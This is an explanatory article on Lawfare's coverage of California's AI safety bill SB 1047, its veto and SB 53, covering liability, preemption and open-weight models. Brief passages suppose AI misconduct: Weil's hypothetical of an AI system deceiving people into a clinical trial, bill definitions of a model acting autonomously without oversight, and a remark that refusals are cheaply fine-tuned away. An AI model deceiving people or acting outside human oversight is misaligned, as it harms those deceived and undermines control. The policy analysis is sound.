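# Lawfare's Coverage of California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Its Veto and SB 53

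## What SB 1047 required and how Lawfare covered it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. "Frontier" models are the largest and most capable general-purpose models of their time. The bill addressed only the worst harms they might help cause, such as a biological attack or the sabotage of critical infrastructure. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, and in 2025 he signed a different law on the same subject, SB 53.

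Lawfare is an online publication on law and national security, published by the Lawfare Institute in cooperation with the Brookings Institution. It runs a daily interview podcast, Lawfare Daily. In 2025 it started a second podcast, Scaling Laws, with the University of Texas School of Law to cover AI law and policy. Lawfare's writers and guests began discussing SB 1047 in May 2024, well before most of the national press.

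### From outline to veto

In a later podcast interview, *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener described the origins of SB 1047. He recalled a series of dinners and salons where people from AI labs and startups discussed safety risks and worried that the only safeguards were the labs' own non-binding pledges. In 2023 he published an "intent bill", an outline meant to draw comment, and texted the link to investors and technology executives, but hardly anyone replied.

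Wiener introduced the full bill on 7 February 2024 and the Senate passed it on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) gives the Senate vote as 32 to 1. Wiener and Dean Ball, one of the bill's most persistent critics, agree that the public argument over it began only around May.

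LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists later amended versions dated 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The August changes followed a letter from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, describes Wiener's amendments. The bill that passed no longer included a proposed new regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and it required developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe, where earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance".

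The Assembly passed the final version on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, so support was no longer nearly unanimous, as it had been in May. By then, several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had come out against the bill, while Elon Musk had backed it. The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

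### What the final bill demanded

Five days after the veto, Lawfare released a podcast episode about it, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Kevin Frazier, a law professor, opened by summarizing the bill's main provisions. His summary mostly matches the enrolled text, the version that both houses passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), but it differs in a few important places.

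Under the enrolled text of SB 1047, a model was a "covered model" only if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (a floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations for $60 million would therefore not have been covered, although Frazier described the test as a certain amount of computing *or* of spending. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, also made someone a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds each year, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which moved only with inflation. No system had yet reached 10^26 operations when Weil (2024) assessed the bill that May in *The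 Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*.

The duties all concerned "critical harm", which a model had to cause or "materially enable". The term took in:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- losses on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a human
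- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Frazier summarized this as mass casualties, $500 million in damage or comparable harm, and said he was not sure what "comparable" included. His summary leaves out the causes of the harm. A $500 million commercial loss would not have counted on size alone, and neither would harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

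Before training a model, a developer had to have cybersecurity in place against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which most people called a kill switch. The definition covered only training and the copies that the developer controlled, though Frazier spoke of shutting down the entire model. This mistake was common, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among the provisions that opponents misdescribed.

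The developer then had to write a safety and security protocol describing its protections, its testing procedure, how the tests dealt with later modifications to the model, and the conditions for a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it, and senior staff had to be responsible for compliance. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy, show the attorney general the full one on request, and review the protocol every year. A catch-all clause required the developer to use reasonable care, a standard borrowed from negligence law, in taking any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks of critical harm.

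The next duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. Frazier called these pre-deployment duties, which is right as long as deployment includes internal use. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

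**Reports and audits.** The developer had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first release or use and every year after that. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. A safety incident was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. Frazier's rundown omits both duties but mentions the annual independent audits, which were due to begin on 1 January 2026. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until a year later, so the first audits could have taken place without them.

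**Computing clusters.** Companies that rent out computing power had their own obligations, which Frazier likened to the "know your customer" rules in banking. These applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to cut off the customer's access.

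SB 1047's whistleblower provisions barred developers from stopping employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it. The operative text protected reports about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it was not a covered model and the employer had broken no law. Frazier and the legislative counsel's digest at the front of the bill described the protection more narrowly, as applying to reports of non-compliance or of dangerous covered models. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks had the same protection. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who had raised the concern.

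The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing. For developers, the main civil penalty was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model right at the cost threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Alan Rozenshtein, who hosted the episode, suggested that the government could act under the bill even where no specific harm had occurred, and Frazier thought that was a fair reading. It is, but the main civil penalty required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while a court could grant an injunction without either.

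A nine-member **Board of Frontier Models** would have approved the state's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five members, one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of infrastructure. The legislature's leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, which would have considerably narrowed the choice of an industry member. The bill also planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, subject to funding, which is also missing from Frazier's list.

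### Lawfare's authors and guests

Three people account for most of the coverage. Frazier hosted or joined every podcast episode listed below. He taught at St. Thomas University College of Law in 2024 and held a Tarbell fellowship at Lawfare. He is now a senior editor at Lawfare and directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law.

Ball was a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and wrote the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He later advised the White House on AI policy but had left by October 2025, when *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) called him a former adviser.

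Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, was an associate professor at the University of Minnesota Law School and an editor at Lawfare. The podcast still introduced him by his Minnesota post in October 2025, but by August 2026 Lawfare listed him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, on leave from Minnesota. That biography now appears under *California Governor Newsom Signs SB-53* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2025). The connection matters because Anthropic helped reshape SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53.

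*Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that Congress should use its power to override state law, known as preemption, on AI safety. Ball and Rozenshtein then debated this position with David Rubenstein, a constitutional scholar at Washburn University, in *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Wiener was a state senator at the time of both his interviews. The first was *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024).

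Two more law professors, Gabriel Weil and Bryan Choi, wrote about liability. Weil teaches torts at Touro Law. Choi, who wrote *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), works in both law and computer science. Lam Tran was a graduate student in science and technology policy at Georgetown.

| Date | Item | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2024 | Article, Weil | Supports the bill; wants strict liability added, so that developers pay for harm however careful they were |
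| 17 June 2024 | Article, Ball and Rozenshtein | Congress should bar states from regulating the development of AI models |
| 5 July 2024 | Podcast, Ball and colleagues | Ball and Rozenshtein argue for a federal decision; Rubenstein replies that preemption is itself a political choice |
| 5 August 2024 | Podcast, Frazier and colleagues | Wiener defends the bill and says he is open to dropping the Frontier Model Division |
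| 26 September 2024 | Article, Choi | Calls the reasonable-care duty a step towards negligence liability, which he favours |
| 4 October 2024 | Podcast, Rozenshtein and colleagues | Ball remains critical but praises published safety plans; Frazier wants Congress to act |
| 1 October 2025 | Podcast, Frazier and Rozenshtein | The hosts go through SB 53 two days after Newsom signed it |
| 21 October 2025 | Article, Tran | Favourable to SB 53 as a possible national blueprint |
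| 21 October 2025 | Podcast, Frazier and colleagues | Wiener explains SB 53 and looks back on SB 1047 |

Lawfare also published an article arguing that developers already face considerable liability under existing tort law if their negligence causes physical harm. Frazier wrote against New York's RAISE Act, a bill similar to SB 53. LawAI replied with a commentary that grouped his piece with Ball and Rozenshtein's article as the work of people who accept that AI could cause disasters but oppose the bills aimed at preventing them. The commentary overstated Ball and Rozenshtein's position as a call to preempt all state AI regulation, when they had proposed leaving states free to regulate many uses of AI. The debate over preemption was still going on in Lawfare in July 2026, when Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected to the sweeping preemption in a federal AI bill that he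 otherwise rated highly.

Of the six items from 2024, only Choi's article and the veto episode deal with the bill as it passed. Weil described the spring draft. Ball and Rozenshtein criticized a version that still had the Frontier Model Division and the reasonable assurance requirement, and Wiener's first interview came out ten days before the date of his August amendments. Some objections in these earlier pieces therefore concern language that the legislature never sent to Newsom.

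## The dispute over developer duties and liability

An objection to an early draft of SB 1047 included an example that illustrates the dispute over liability. Ball and Rozenshtein imagined a Russian speaker using ChatGPT to write a phishing email that tricks an employee of an American power plant into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. The attacker then shuts down the plant, causing $600 million in damage, above the bill's $500 million threshold. The attacker is plainly to blame, but an American court is unlikely to collect money from someone in Russia. Should OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have to pay?

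Lawfare's contributors mostly agreed on the technical facts, including that nobody yet knew how to make a very capable model reliably safe, but they disagreed about developers' liability in this kind of case. Weil concluded that developers should pay for whatever harm their models cause. Ball and Rozenshtein thought that states should not hold developers liable for users' misconduct until engineers had worked out proper standards. Choi wanted courts to consider how careful the developers had been.

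### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil wrote in May 2024 about an April Senate draft of the bill, which gave developers two ways to comply. A developer could certify that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had or might develop a hazardous capability, such as substantially helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Otherwise it had to adopt safeguards much like those in the final bill, including a written protocol that gave reasonable assurance against critical harm.

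Weil supported these rules but was troubled by how they treated a developer that followed them and still caused a disaster. A developer that had concluded in good faith, reasonably but wrongly, that its model was harmless would not have broken the law. If it had taken the listed precautions, the attorney general would have had to prove that its safety plan failed to provide reasonable assurance, which would have been extremely hard if nobody had thought of a better plan at the time. Developers would therefore have had a strong legal reason to take the listed precautions but hardly any to look for additional ones.

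Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for precautions that no legislature had listed, because having been careful would no longer be a defence. Weil based the proposal on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers blasting and crop dusting. The doctrine applies when an activity is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even if everyone takes reasonable care. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is certainly uncommon. But *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that courts are hesitant to add to the list of such activities, and that they rarely impose strict liability on a manufacturer for a dangerous object that has left its control. Weil's rule would therefore probably have needed legislation.

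Weil also objected to the penalty formula. The April draft capped penalties at 10 and 30 percent of all nonlabor training costs, while the final bill applied the same percentages only to the cost of computing power. For a model with $100 million in nonlabor training costs, the draft's caps would be $10 million and $30 million, or 2 and 6 percent of the $500 million harm threshold. Weil's main complaint was that training costs are easy to measure but may have little to do with risk. A cheap model that was very good at designing pathogens would carry a lower maximum penalty than an expensive one that posed much less danger.

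Comparing only the caps understates the draft's sanctions, because the draft also allowed compensatory damages, punitive damages and shutdown orders. The final bill based its cap on a narrower set of costs, which lowered the maximum for any developer with other nonlabor costs.

Even if the law sets no cap on damages, a company cannot pay more than it has. If a lab would go bankrupt at $10 billion, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe than a $10 billion one. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In the paper's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent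 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

That is 200 times the compensation, and Weil admits that courts dislike such multiples and normally require malice or recklessness. The arithmetic is also a problem, because the developer pays the $2 billion only if a revealing accident happens and someone wins a lawsuit over it. If the chance of that is one in ten, the developer's expected cost is $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Weil accepts a version of this point, acknowledging that his scheme works badly if such accidents are unlikely.

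His last proposal was compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models. Insurance would make more money available to victims, and a reckless lab would have to convince a cautious insurer before it could deploy a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues were also interested in compulsory insurance, but they doubted that insurers could price a risk so uncertain and potentially so large. The final bill contained neither strict liability nor compulsory insurance, and it allowed punitive damages only under California's ordinary statute, which reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud.

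Under strict liability, the power company in the phishing case would not have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. It would still have to show that ChatGPT wrote the email and that the email led to the damage. OpenAI's one decent remaining defence would be that the model behaved predictably. Weil wanted strict liability at least for harm from unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour, and a model can be expected to write a fluent email on request.

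### A presumption that users are responsible

Ball and Rozenshtein wanted Congress to stop states from going beyond a rebuttable presumption that users are responsible for what they do with a model. They compared AI with cars. A driver who hits someone while looking at a phone is clearly at fault, but a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail usually is not. Nobody can yet divide responsibility this clearly for a general-purpose model. They suggested that there might have been no cars if the first carmakers had needed to meet "reasonable" safety standards without any guidance.

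They did not want full immunity, and they expected the right rule to change as models became more capable. Still, their proposal would have reduced victims' ability to sue. Tort law already imposes a general duty of care on almost everyone, including people who work with new technology, so victims can normally sue companies in a new industry before detailed standards exist.

Under this presumption, the power company would have to rebut the assumption that the attacker was responsible and OpenAI was not. Ball and Rozenshtein did not say what evidence would be enough. If the company failed, it would probably have to bear the loss itself or pass it on to insurers and customers, because it could not recover the money from the attacker.

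Ball (2025) later proposed a more developed form of protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could opt in to certification by private bodies under government oversight, which would shield them from tort liability for customers' misuse. If OpenAI were certified, it would have a defence in the phishing case that did not depend on a presumption. Van der Merwe and colleagues had already warned that such conditional shields reduce the incentive to do more than the standard requires.

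Ball and Rozenshtein also thought that SB 1047 left causation unclear. The draft they discussed in June counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. A criminal can get a decent English email from a translator or an accomplice, so OpenAI would probably have had a good defense. They feared that an attack might leave no detailed record of what the model had done, and that a judge or jury would have to guess. This is a real difficulty, but it usually hurts the plaintiff, who has to prove causation. With a hosted chatbot, the record may well exist. In the podcast episode by Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball pointed out that OpenAI knows what ChatGPT's users ask for.

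### Wiener's answers

Ball and Rozenshtein described the bill as requiring developers to give reasonable assurance, under oath, that their models were "unable" to cause catastrophic harm. When Frazier and colleagues interviewed Wiener in August, Frazier raised a similar objection, asking how a developer could prove a negative. Wiener replied that the bill required reasonable assurance, not proof. Developers had to test for a real risk of catastrophe and take reasonable steps to reduce it, but they did not have to eliminate it.

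The drafts mostly support Wiener. A redlined version from the California Legislature required reasonable assurance that a model did not have a hazardous capability, which is close to "unable", but only from developers that wanted an exemption. Under the scheme Weil described, a developer that could not give this assurance could adopt the safeguards instead. By July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) was summarizing the duty as reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which allows for some risk and some doubt.

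But Ball and Rozenshtein were right about the oath. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill originally had a criminal penalty for lying to the government, which the August amendments made civil. Some people at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would send developers to prison, a claim Wiener had told Frazier was "absolutely false". Before the amendments, a developer could have faced prosecution for lying in a certification, though not prison for an honest mistake about a model.

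Wiener's second answer was that the large labs had already promised to do the testing, at the White House and at a summit in Seoul, and that the bill only held them to it. The labs had made those promises, but the bill went well beyond them. The draft also had rules on shutdowns, cloud customers and whistleblowers, and it let the state sue for large penalties before anyone had suffered harm. Wiener also played down the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, saying that it would receive reports and that its only power would be to adjust the computing threshold. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a spring draft, the division would also advise the attorney general on potential violations and issue safety standards.

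Finally, Wiener said that people could already sue AI developers, and that the liability they faced was far broader than anything in the bill. He was right about the breadth. Ordinary negligence covers a $50,000 injury as well as a $500 million disaster, and the bill's enrolled text, published by the California Legislature, expressly preserved existing rights and remedies. But such cases can be hard to win. Ball argues in a later Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, that software has long had an "implicit liability wall", partly because lawyers have struggled to say what standard of care a software developer owes. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue for penalties and injunctions that existing law did not provide.

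### Tort law as a gap-filler or a centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues give the most careful account of what existing law could do. In one of their examples, a company releases a model without properly checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company would plausibly be liable if reasonable safeguards would have prevented this. Courts tend not to hold a defendant liable when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, but AI companies have themselves warned about misuse, which makes that defence harder to use. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, and different states could easily reach different results for AI.

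The power company would find foreseeability easier to prove than the rest of its case, because criminals are widely known to write phishing emails. It would also have to show that OpenAI's safeguards fell below reasonable care and that better ones would have prevented the attack. The last point is doubtful if the attacker could have got the same email elsewhere.

Overall, they thought tort law should fill the gap until proper regulation arrived and support it afterwards. But lawsuits are slow, most settle before a court can clarify the law, and damages cannot deter harms larger than the company's assets. The threat of negligence suits may also lead a developer to investigate dangers less closely, because a victim could later use its findings as evidence against it. They suggested that legislatures could require the investigation or count it in the developer's favour. SB 1047's final text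 did both. It required developers to test and keep records, and it had courts consider the rigour of their investigation when judging their care.

According to the ALI Adviser's summary in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan has since put this concern more strongly, arguing that tort liability is "actively perverse" in some respects and that regulation is urgently needed.

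In his August reply, Weil argued that liability should be the main tool and regulation should fill the gaps. He reasoned that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, a problem that liability addresses directly. He also argued that a jury has more to go on than a regulator, because it decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way, while a regulator has to decide in advance which precautions are worth their cost, usually knowing less than the labs do. Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that strict liability would discourage work whose benefits go mostly to other people. Weil replied that governments should subsidize those benefits directly rather than relieve developers of the cost of their risks.

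He conceded a lot to regulation, though. Labs may be unable to protect their models from foreign government hackers, no matter how much they would owe after a theft. Tort law cannot easily address political disinformation, or a race between companies that makes each of them less careful.

Choi, who defended ordinary negligence, wanted courts to examine what the people who build, test and maintain a system did, because a focus on the technology lets them distance themselves from its effects. Under negligence, developers have to know the established techniques of their field but need not adopt cutting-edge research. Following industry practice is not always enough, since a whole industry can be careless. Choi thought that a "customary care" standard, like the one for doctors, might suit AI better while experts still disagreed. A developer would then avoid liability if it followed a recognized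 school of practice, even one that most experts rejected.

Choi's objection to strict liability, like Weil's case for it, rests on developers not knowing how to prevent harm. Strict liability is supposed to make the better-informed party use what it knows to prevent harm. If developers do not know how to do that at reasonable cost, Choi argued, strict liability works only as a penalty. Weil would reply that the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to find out, whereas negligence law requires only precautions that are already well established. Weil's argument is stronger for a lab that could learn more by spending more on safety research. Where research would not help in time, strict liability can still make a lab delay or cancel a release, and Choi accepted that people who think AI is not ready for the public should prefer strict liability.

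In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, part of the same Lawfare series, Sharkey (2024) preferred to look for defects in the product because developers' practices are often opaque. Choi doubted that this would differ much from negligence, since courts now judge most product defects by what was reasonable.

### Anthropic's letter and the amendments

While the lawyers debated these theories, Anthropic asked the legislature for something close to a negligence rule. In a "support if amended" letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) argued that the state should not prescribe safety practices while they were still a matter of research. Its own safety policy had taken months to draft, and the company found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. It proposed that developers write and publish their own safety plans. A developer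 would share liability for a catastrophe if a defect in its plan had contributed to it.

Ball and Rozenshtein had asked why a state should single out AI when it did not require Apple to certify that nobody could misuse a MacBook. In its letter, Anthropic responded to almost the same comparison by arguing that a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Such training works better for a bioweapon than for a phishing email, which may look just like an ordinary request to reset a password.

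Wiener accepted many of the requests in August, though by no means all.

| Anthropic's request in July | The enrolled bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Allow enforcement before harm only for missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | The main civil penalty required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek an injunction over any violation |
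| Make the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care | Included |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing for computing and models | Removed |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Protect only developers' direct employees as whistleblowers | Contractors stayed protected |
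| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

Ball said in the veto episode that "support if amended" is a polite Californian way of saying "oppose". But Anthropic's view changed as the bill was amended. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the company's own version and the original, and that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It still worried that the compulsory audits would cover even the duty of reasonable care, and that officials could use the state's rules for auditors to bring back the prescriptive enforcement that the amendments had mostly removed.

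In deciding whether a developer had met the new standard of reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. Ball said the comparison with other developers would count for a large part of the judgment. The bill gave that comparison no special weight and made none of the considerations conclusive, so a court could still have found every developer's precautions inadequate.

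Ball liked the published plans but was unsure what reasonable care would mean for models that were improving so quickly. Frazier added that nobody knew which tests would reveal whether a model could cause critical harm. These are fair doubts, but negligence law always leaves some of these questions to the court, and the bill offered developers more guidance than existing law does.

"Materially enable" was the vaguer phrase, and the final bill did not define it. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the bill covered only those that the model conducted or provided "precise instructions" for. Writing one phishing email is neither, so the bill would have applied only if a court stretched the catch-all category to cover it. OpenAI would therefore probably have escaped liability under the final bill, as it would have under the June draft, but with less argument about how much the chatbot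 had helped. If the model had chosen the targets, sent the emails and broken into the plant's network itself, the bill would have covered the attack, and liability would have depended on how careful OpenAI had been. For the simple email, the power company would have had to sue for ordinary negligence. Only strict liability would have clearly improved its chances, and the presumption of user responsibility would have made its case even harder.

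In the same episode, Frazier was troubled by how much influence OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had over the bill and the debate around it. He said legislators should hear from the companies they regulate, but that the labs will always find a reason to object if a bill is judged by whether they like it. As an example, he cited a letter from OpenAI that Wiener had celebrated. This sounds more like Anthropic's August letter, as OpenAI's letter expressed concern, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

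The record only partly supports Frazier. Wiener refused several of Anthropic's requests, Google and Meta stayed critical, and Anthropic ended up cautiously favourable, which does not fit Frazier's prediction. But the labs' influence did not depend only on lobbying. The bill required courts to compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, which made the labs' own plans part of the legal standard. Outside experts had no comparable way to shape that standard.

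## Open-weight models and whether a state should regulate AI development

If OpenAI catches a customer using ChatGPT to plan an attack, it can close the account and retrain the model to refuse similar requests. Meta has no such control over Llama, a family of models whose weights it has put online for anyone to download. People run Llama on their own machines, where Meta cannot see what they ask, and they can fine-tune their copies to stop refusing requests. If Meta later finds that a model is dangerous, it can remove the download but cannot recall copies people already have.

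The same freedom makes these models useful. Ball and Rozenshtein point out that researchers can study their internals and businesses can adapt them without handing sensitive data to another company. SB 1047 did not exempt open-weight models, and its critics doubted that anyone could comply with the bill and still release a very capable one.

### Whether the bill banned open-weight models

In the veto episode with his colleagues, Rozenshtein said that, as he read it, the bill "basically banned open source", if not for Llama 3 then for its more capable successors. He reasoned that the bill made developers liable for what users did and required a kill switch, which anyone with the weights could remove. He admitted that he liked open-source AI on almost ideological grounds.

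Ball corrected Rozenshtein, saying that the drafters had lifted the kill switch requirement for open-source models. Strictly speaking, Meta would still have had to be able to shut down Llama on its own servers, but not on anyone else's.

Wiener had explained this change when Frazier and colleagues interviewed him in August 2024. He also said that if someone fine-tuned an open model heavily enough, it effectively became that person's model and the original developer was no longer responsible for it. The final bill set two thresholds for how much fine-tuning this took, of which Frazier mentioned only the $10 million in cost. If Meta had released a covered model, a company that passed both thresholds while adapting it would have taken on a developer's duties, including a kill switch for its own copies. A company that spent $1 million would not have taken on those duties, and Meta would have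 stayed responsible for the risks of that version.

According to Frazier, some people thought the $10 million rule was a fair compromise, while Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, worried about its effect on academics and nonprofits. Few university labs spend $10 million on fine-tuning one model. The greater danger to them was that Meta would stop releasing models they could work on.

The rule did little about the main difficulty, because training away a model's refusals costs far less than $10 million. In August, Frazier asked Wiener how the developer of a model like Llama 3.1 could give reasonable assurance that a bad actor abroad would not modify it slightly and use it to cause a critical harm. Wiener replied that he was not a technologist. He mentioned red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things, and said that Meta had promised to do safety testing.

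Testing can show whether a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, but it cannot stop people from removing them after the weights are released. Under SB 1047, a developer could therefore have released a covered model's weights if tests suggested that the model would add little to the risk of catastrophe even without safeguards. If tests suggested that the model without safeguards would help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would probably have had to keep the weights private, unless it had found safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

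Ball still had a similar doubt after the amendments. He could not see how SB 1047 would be compatible with open versions of the much more capable models he expected in three or four years, and supporters' explanations had not persuaded him. "Banned" is too strong a word for the models of early 2024, which fell below the computing threshold. Rozenshtein was roughly right about the bill's effect on a future model with dangerous capabilities.

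Weil thought restricting dangerous releases was justified. Wiener said he supported open source and did not want to ban it, but that open models could also cause harm and should not be exempt. He noted that even Lawrence Lessig, a well-known advocate of open source, had raised concerns about Meta's approach. Frazier was more worried about market power. He feared that one company or a small group might dominate AI as Western Union had dominated the telegraph, and noted that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saw open models as a source of competition. Khan never took a public position on the bill.

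### Ball and Rozenshtein's case for preemption

Whatever California decided about open weights would have affected people everywhere, because developers release models over the internet and most of the big labs are in the state. Ball and Rozenshtein argued in June 2024 that Congress should therefore stop states from regulating model development, even if Congress chose not to regulate it.

Ball and Rozenshtein distinguished three levels of regulation. Model-level regulation covers how companies build and release models, through licences, mandatory safety standards or bills like SB 1047. Use-level regulation sets rules for AI in particular settings, such as classrooms or insurance companies. Conduct-level regulation relies on general laws, such as those against fraud, that apply whatever tool someone uses. They wanted federal preemption to focus on the model level. States could still decide,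 for example, whether employers may use AI in job searches. They admitted that the levels overlap and that even a careful federal law would probably block some state rules on use or conduct.

The first of their three reasons was expertise. They doubted that California, with a $60 billion budget deficit and government pay scales, could recruit people to oversee such complex technology. State legislators also lack access to classified intelligence about the risks. On the podcast by Ball and colleagues that July, Rozenshtein conceded that California, as big as a medium-sized European country, could probably do it if any state could. The August amendments weakened this objection by removing the Frontier Model Division, though the state would still have had to write rules for auditors and adjust the computing thresholds.

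They also feared that rules would differ from state to state, because a developer needs to sell the same model to as many customers as possible to recover what it spent on computing. They argued that standards for AI models should be the same across the country, as electrical outlets are.

Their main reason was that SB 1047 would have let one state choose how much risk the whole country should accept in return for the benefits of AI, though most Americans cannot vote for California's legislators. Rozenshtein called the acceptable level of risk a question of values, which better technical knowledge would not settle. He was comfortable with California setting strict emission rules for cars, even though they affect carmakers nationwide, because the smog is in Los Angeles, whereas a catastrophic biological attack has no special connection to the state.

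Ball and Rozenshtein suggested that Congress might have deliberately held back from regulating AI models, rather than just being slow to act. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group had recommended $32 billion of federal spending on AI research, but on model-level rules it only asked committees to work out when testing before release might be warranted. Ball and Rozenshtein also did not want Congress to wait and override state laws only if they became too burdensome, because companies make large investments in AI years in advance.

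Besides the presumption that users are responsible, they proposed protecting the distribution of open-weight models from state licensing, mandatory standards and liability. They suggested that Congress could also bar states from applying a rule to closed models if it would interfere with open ones. By their own account, most model-level rules are hard to reconcile with open weights, so this extension could have exempted ChatGPT from most of SB 1047 even though ChatGPT is a closed model.

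The other proposal would leave technical standards to federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A state could require its own agencies to buy only software that met a NIST standard, but it could not make private companies follow it until the federal government did so. If that never happened, there would be no binding standards. Rozenshtein accepted this in the July episode, saying that if the national consensus was against safety legislation, "that's how stuff works."

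Several members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and Ball named Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. Federal politicians rarely comment on state bills, but Ball thought they had good reason to because this one was "approximately federal" in its reach. He knew of no federal policymaker who had supported it. Frazier responded that those who had called AI safety a matter for Congress should now pass legislation.

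### Rubenstein's replies

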